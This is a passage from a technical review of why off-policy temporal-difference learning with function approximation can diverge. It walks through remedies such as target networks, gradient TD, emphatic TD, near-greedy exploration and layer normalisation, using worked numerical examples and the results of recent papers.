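Freezing the copy for longer can also make a stable method diverge. If the second state's feature is −2 instead of 2, its value is −2w, and the target for the first state has the opposite sign to w. Ordinary TD learning then shrinks w by about 30% per update, but fitting the frozen target completely would set w to −1.98w̄, overshooting zero by more each time. With α = 0.1, learning converges if the agent refreshes the copy at least every 10 updates and diverges if it waits 11 or more updates. Wu and colleagues prove that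 ordinary TD learning can converge when the fully fitted method does not, and vice versa. They also show that when some features are redundant, extra updates per refresh can cause divergence unless the step size is small enough.

### Conditions that guarantee convergence

A target network therefore guarantees convergence only under additional conditions. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) adds a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regularisation. Its target network moves slowly towards the main weights instead of jumping to them, and two projections limit the size of the target network's weights. In the one-transition example, a penalty of strength η changes the fully fitted weight from 2γw̄ to 2γw̄/(1 + η), so repeated fitting converges if η is above 2γ − 1, which is 0.98 when γ is 0.99. The paper's proofs cover linear Q-learning with a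 behaviour policy that changes during training.

The penalty also changes the solution. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Manek and Kolter that the regularised solution can be less accurate than leaving every weight at zero. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the unregularised solution can be arbitrarily inaccurate when the features can't represent the true values, whereas their regularised solution has a bounded error.

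Fellows and colleagues keep the solution unchanged and rely on the refresh period instead. The weights approach a region around the solution if the fully fitted method is stable, the step size is fixed and small enough, and the agent makes enough updates between refreshes. A smaller step size makes that region smaller. But if the step size shrinks towards zero during training, the target network no longer improves stability, because even many updates then move the weights only a little.

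Their result covers nonlinear approximators, but it requires the error for a frozen target to curve upwards in every direction throughout the relevant region, a condition neural networks may not meet. They suggest adding a regularisation term for stability, one that is zero when the main and frozen weights are equal and so doesn't move the solution. This doesn't prevent divergence in the one-transition example. The two weights are equal at the start of each freeze, so the term is zero and the first step is still away from zero. Because the example has only one weight, a stable fit then settles further from zero than it started.

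Che and colleagues get convergence by combining frozen targets with over-parameterisation, which means using more weights than there are distinct state-action pairs in the data. A linear approximator can then fit every target exactly, as a table would. If the data cover all states and actions, the combination is guaranteed to converge under any sampling distribution, provided the step size is small enough and the targets stay frozen for long enough. Baird's problem and the two-state example show that neither change is enough by itself. In their comparison on Baird's problem, the combination converged about 200 times faster than minimising the Bellman error.

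Real datasets usually cover only some states and actions, so an agent may bootstrap from a next state that it never updates. The approximator may greatly exaggerate that state's value. Complete episodes avoid this because every next state is either the end of the episode or the start of another recorded transition. For Q-learning, Che and colleagues also restrict the maximum to actions that appear in the data. When they reweighted the data by raw ratios of action probabilities in a small navigation task, learning diverged even with complete episodes. Normalising the ratios prevented the divergence by stopping a few extreme ones from dominating.

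Two papers from 2026 study target networks without these modifications. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proves that plain linear Q-learning converges to the exact solution if the fully fitted method is stable, the step size is suitable and the freeze period is long enough. The best-looking action can change whenever the weights do, which switches the agent from one linear update to another. Lee therefore requires errors to shrink under every possible sequence of switches. A copy that moves gradually also works under the same stability condition if it moves slowly enough. The main proofs use average updates. Stability at both a period of one and a very long period does not guarantee stability at the periods in between. A follow-up, *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026), replaces the single period with a weighted average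 over all periods, so the choice can vary continuously between the two extremes.

*A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (Van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) covers random samples and any refresh period. The analysis compares how much closer one update brings different settings of the main weights when the target is frozen, and how far the update's result shifts when the frozen weights change. If the first effect outweighs the shift and the sampling noise, the weights approach a region around the solution. In the one-transition example, this requires γ to be below 0.5, the same range in which ordinary TD learning is stable.

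The condition in van der Werf and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on the refresh period, so whenever it holds, learning also converges without a target network. The theorem therefore can't explain how a longer freeze prevents divergence on Baird's problem. A longer freeze reduces the error more per refresh, but it doesn't improve the bound on the final error. The condition can be checked directly for linear values but has to be assumed for neural networks.

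## Remedies that change the update, the data or the network

Remedies other than target networks make the update follow a true gradient, reweight the data, restrict how the agent explores, or limit how strongly the network links one state's value to another's.

### Gradient TD

Baird's residual gradient is stable but may converge to the wrong values. In 2008 Sutton, Csaba Szepesvári and Hamid Maei introduced gradient TD, which performs gradient descent on a different error. Its 2009 successor, TDC (TD with gradient correction), minimises the projected Bellman error.

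To compute this error, start with the Bellman errors of all the states. A linear approximator usually can't change its values in exactly that pattern, so replace the pattern with the closest one the features can produce, counting states more heavily the more often they appear in the data. The mean square of the result is

PBE(w) = E[ρδx]ᵀ E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[ρδx]

Here x is the feature vector of the state the agent leaves, and E is an average over the data. E[ρδx] is the average TD update, so the error is zero exactly when ordinary TD learning would, on average, leave the weights unchanged. Gradient TD is therefore designed to find the same solution as TD learning, even in problems where TD learning would diverge from it.

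The gradient of this error is a product of averages, two of which involve the next state, so a single sample can't stand in for both. TDC solves this with a second weight vector v, which the agent trains so that v·x(S) predicts the TD error at S:

w ← w + αρ[δ x(S) − γ (v·x(S)) x(S′)]

v ← v + βρ[δ − v·x(S)] x(S)

The first term in the update of w is the ordinary TD update, and the second is the correction. If estimates at S have been below their targets, the correction lowers the value of the next state, which lowers the target.

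In the one-transition example, take γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and a second step size β of 0.5, and start with w = 10 and v = 0. The first update is pure TD learning and raises w to 10.98. The second raises it only to 11.09, because v has begun to predict the error. The third lowers it to 10.62, and w then oscillates towards zero. If β is below about 0.108, v learns too slowly for the correction to keep up, and w diverges.

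TDC also prevents divergence on Baird's problem, but it learns very slowly. With α = 0.005 and β = 0.05, the projected Bellman error is close to zero after 1,000 steps, but the root mean squared error of the values is still almost 2. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, tried many pairs of step sizes with γ = 0.9, where ordinary TD learning still diverges. Many pairs made the values oscillate heavily, and the best pair left an error above 2 after 10,000 steps.

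Yao found that v soon predicts the TD errors of all seven states almost perfectly. Replacing v·x(S) with δ in the update of w gives δ(x(S) − γx(S′)), the residual-gradient update. TDC therefore becomes as slow as the residual-gradient method at the seventh state, where halving the value takes about 2,800 updates with Yao's settings.

Yao attributes TDC's slowness to the matrix E[xxᵀ], which has no inverse because the problem has eight weights but only seven states. That can't be the whole explanation, because TDC would also be slow with a table, whose matrix does have an inverse. In both cases the features can produce any pattern of errors, so the projection removes nothing and TDC minimises the ordinary Bellman error.

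The variant TDRC adds a penalty that pulls v towards zero, and in Yao's runs it learned much faster than TDC. The penalty weakens the correction, so the method behaves more like ordinary TD learning and can become unstable again. In the one-transition example, v settles at δ/(1 + η) for a penalty of strength η, and w shrinks only if η is below 2γ − 1, or 0.98. At the usual setting of η = 1, w would grow, though very slowly. Yao's own algorithm, Impression GTD, needs only one step size and a buffer of past transitions, and it brought the value error close to zero.

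Convergence proofs for TDC usually require the step size of w to shrink to zero relative to that of v, but in practice both are often constant. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps this requirement but removes two others. Samples can come from one continuous stream of experience instead of independent draws, and the weights do not have to be forced to stay within a fixed region. The result is the first proof that linear off-policy TDC converges with probability 1 when it uses eligibility traces, a running memory of recent features that lets one TD error update several earlier states.

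Most proofs also assume that the matrix relating the weights to the average TD update is invertible. Na and Lee (2026), in *R-GTD*, drop this assumption by adding a penalty on the size of the values and a third weight vector. The penalty moves the solution slightly, and less so when the projected Bellman error is weighted more heavily. They still assume that no feature is redundant, so their proof doesn't cover the textbook version of Baird's problem.

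For deep networks, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues replaced v·x(S) with a second network that predicts the error of a multi-step target (*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, 2025). They added the method to PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a value network together. Over 30 runs per task, the new version clearly beat PPO on two simulated robots and performed about the same on two others, but they had tuned it on these tasks and left PPO at its default settings. Their action-value method, QRC(λ), beat an equally tuned version without the correction in all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. TDC still has no convergence proof for nonlinear approximators.

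That advantage disappeared in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026), which introduced a rule that takes smaller steps on weights that have recently had a strong effect on the estimates. With this rule, the ordinary semi-gradient method matched or outperformed its gradient-TD counterpart on all seven robot tasks, and the two performed similarly on MinAtar. On the humanoid robot, the same semi-gradient method learned nothing when only the step-size rule was changed, to either plain gradient descent or a direct application of Adam. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from poorly chosen step sizes. These experiments are also a weak test of off-policy stability, since the agents learned from data that their current or very recent policies had produced.

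### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD, which Sutton, Rupam Mahmood and Martha White published in 2016, keeps the ordinary TD error and changes how much each update counts. It needs only one weight vector and one step size. A single running number M, the emphasis, multiplies each update:

M ← γ ρ₋ M + 1

w ← w + α M ρ δ x(S)

Here ρ₋ is the probability ratio of the previous action, and M is 0 before the first step. The emphasis grows while the agent keeps taking actions the target policy would take, and returns to 1 after an action that policy would never take.

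Suppose state B in the one-transition example has two actions, one that stays at B and one that returns to A. The target policy always stays, and the behaviour policy takes each action with probability 1/2. Under the behaviour policy, the agent is therefore in A a third of the time and in B two thirds of the time. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards, the average TD update is +0.30αw, so w diverges.

The target policy would stay at B forever, so B should receive nearly all the updates. Emphasis leaves the total weight on A at 1/3 but raises the weight on B from 2/3 to 99.7. The average update becomes −3.7αw, so w shrinks if the step size is small enough.

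In general, M adds up the discounted chances that the target policy would have reached the current state from each earlier one. The weighted data therefore resemble those from an agent that starts in the states the behaviour policy visits and follows the target policy from there, stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step. This counts as on-policy training, for which linear TD learning is stable.

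The weight on B varies enormously around its average. Every time the agent stays at B, ρ is 2, so M is multiplied by 1.98 and increased by 1. Half of all the updates at B have an M of 1.99, but after ten stays in a row, which happen in only one visit in 1,024, M is about 2,800. Each further stay is half as likely but nearly doubles M, so its contribution to the average barely falls while its contribution to the average square almost doubles, which makes the variance infinite. In a short run, the rare large weights that make the method stable may not occur, and when they do, they cause huge steps.

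Baird's problem is worse because the behavior policy takes the target policy's action with a probability of only 1/7. Each time the agent takes that action, M grows roughly sevenfold, and taking it five times in a row raises M from 1 to about 18,700. When the average updates are computed exactly, with α = 0.03, the values oscillate and then converge to zero. With sampled transitions, the variance is so high that consistent results are almost impossible to get, even though emphatic TD provably converges.

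### Keeping behaviour close to the target policy

An agent can avoid producing unsuitable data instead of reweighting them. In 2018 Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent mostly took the action it currently rated best, but they also knew of no analysis that explained the absence of divergence.

Meyn's 2024 proof and the follow-up by Liu and colleagues cover linear Q-learning when the agent chooses action a in state s with probability

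ε/|A| + (1 − ε) × exp(κ q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(κ q(s,b))

where |A| is the number of actions and q(s,a) is the estimated action value. A fraction ε of the choices is uniformly random, and the rest favour actions with higher estimates. The number κ sets how strongly. It equals a constant κ₀ while the weight vector's length is below 1, and κ₀ divided by that length afterwards.

This scaling keeps the policy from changing too abruptly, because doubling large weights leaves its action probabilities unchanged. The agent's data also stay close to the data that the greedy policy, Q-learning's target policy, would produce. When the weights are large, rewards barely affect the update, and nearly on-policy TD learning shrinks the weights on average.

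The proof requires a small enough ε and a large enough κ₀. The environment must have finitely many states, and random behaviour must be able to reach any state from any other without getting locked into a fixed cycle. The step size must decrease over time at a suitable rate.

The example with states A and B, which has a fixed target policy, suggests how small ε may have to be. In that example, ordinary TD learning is stable only if the behaviour policy stays at B at least 96% of the time. An agent that chooses at random on 10% of its steps would leave B 5% of the time, which is too often. With γ = 0.999, the behaviour policy could leave B only about 0.4% of the time.

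Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues show that the expected squared length of the weight vector at time t is at most

C₁ ‖w₀‖² / (t + t₀)^c + C₂

when the step size falls in proportion to 1/(t + t₀). The first term disappears with time, so the agent eventually forgets its starting weights w₀, however large. The second term never shrinks. It depends on γ, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward and feature vector. With a table, Q-learning under a similar policy converges to the correct values, but with linear values the bound guarantees neither accurate values nor a good policy.

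The weights may never settle, because the agent's policy changes with them. Data from one policy can move the weights until a different action looks best, and data from the new policy can then move them back. The weights of Sarsa, an on-policy method, are known to wander like this within a bounded region, whatever the step size. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) cites Meyn's view that boundedness is usually the best one can hope for without strong assumptions about the problem.

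A bound on the average across runs also doesn't guarantee that a single run stays bounded. Liu and colleagues construct a random sequence that shrinks a little at each step but, with probability 1/(n + 1) at step n, jumps up by the fourth root of n + 1. Its average never exceeds 1, yet almost every run eventually passes any given limit. They rule out such jumps in linear Q-learning because one update can change the weights only in proportion to the step size and the weights' current length. They use this to prove that individual runs approach a bounded region with probability 1 and to establish how fast.

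With this remedy, the agent loses much of what off-policy training offers. The guarantee doesn't cover learning from a fixed dataset or from another agent's behaviour, or learning about many policies at once.

### Normalising the network

Layer normalisation takes the outputs of one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Every state's feature vector then has the same length, apart from any rescaling the network learns afterwards.

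Suppose the last layer is linear and the feature vectors are fixed and equal in length. An update that raises the estimate for S by one unit then raises the estimate for S′ by at most one unit, because the dot product of two vectors of equal length can't exceed the dot product of one with itself. The target therefore rises by at most γ, and the gap between the target and the estimate for S shrinks. The one-transition example diverges only because B's feature is twice as large as A's.

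Giving feature vectors equal lengths isn't enough to prevent divergence when updates from several states add up. In the textbook version of Baird's problem, all seven feature vectors already have length √5, yet learning diverges for γ above about 0.88. Subtracting each vector's mean doesn't help either. With layer normalisation applied to these fixed features, the earlier reduction to two values shows that learning diverges over a wider range, for γ above about 0.78.

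A large enough penalty on the weights prevents divergence. If the features are scaled to length 1 and rewards are ignored, a small TD update changes half the squared length of the weight vector w by about αa(γb − a), where a and b are the value estimates for S and S′. This change is at most αγ²b²/4, and b² is at most the squared length of w. A penalty of strength η reduces the same quantity by αη times the squared length of w. The weights therefore shrink on average whenever η exceeds γ²/4 (about 0.245 for γ = 0.99), whichever states the data come from.

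A penalty this large can badly distort the values. For example, if a single state leads back to itself with a reward of 1, its true value is 100, but TD learning with this penalty settles at about 3.9. Normalisation also has a drawback, since the network must give the same value to states whose features differ only in overall size.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that layer normalisation combined with a weight penalty can make TD learning converge in sufficiently wide networks, even with off-policy data. Its method uses neither a target network, which slows learning by delaying updates, nor a large replay buffer, which takes up memory.

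Gallici and colleagues' practical algorithm, PQN (parallelised Q-network), is Q-learning with layer normalisation and many copies of the environment running in parallel. They report that it is competitive on Atari with Rainbow, a more elaborate descendant of DQN. It also matches specialised methods on the survival game Craftax and on Smax, a set of cooperative combat tasks. It can train up to 50 times faster than DQN without needing more experience.

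These results don't isolate the effect of layer normalisation, because PQN also weakens the other two ingredients. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes PQN's targets as mixtures of multi-step returns, which reduce bootstrapping. PQN also trains on fresh data, and *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) groups it with PPO as a method that collects data on-policy, although PQN's target still uses the action with the highest estimated value. PQN's stability is therefore weak evidence that layer normalisation would keep training stable on old or unrelated data. In other deep Q-learning methods, performance still depends heavily on the target network.

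The type of normalisation matters too. Gallici and colleagues found that batch normalisation made PQN worse. Batch normalisation standardises each unit across a batch of states, so a state's value depends on which other states are in the batch. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PQN uses the same weights to make predictions, compute targets and choose actions, but each step processes a different mix of states. The same state can therefore get a different value in each step. Layer normalisation avoids this because it treats every state separately.
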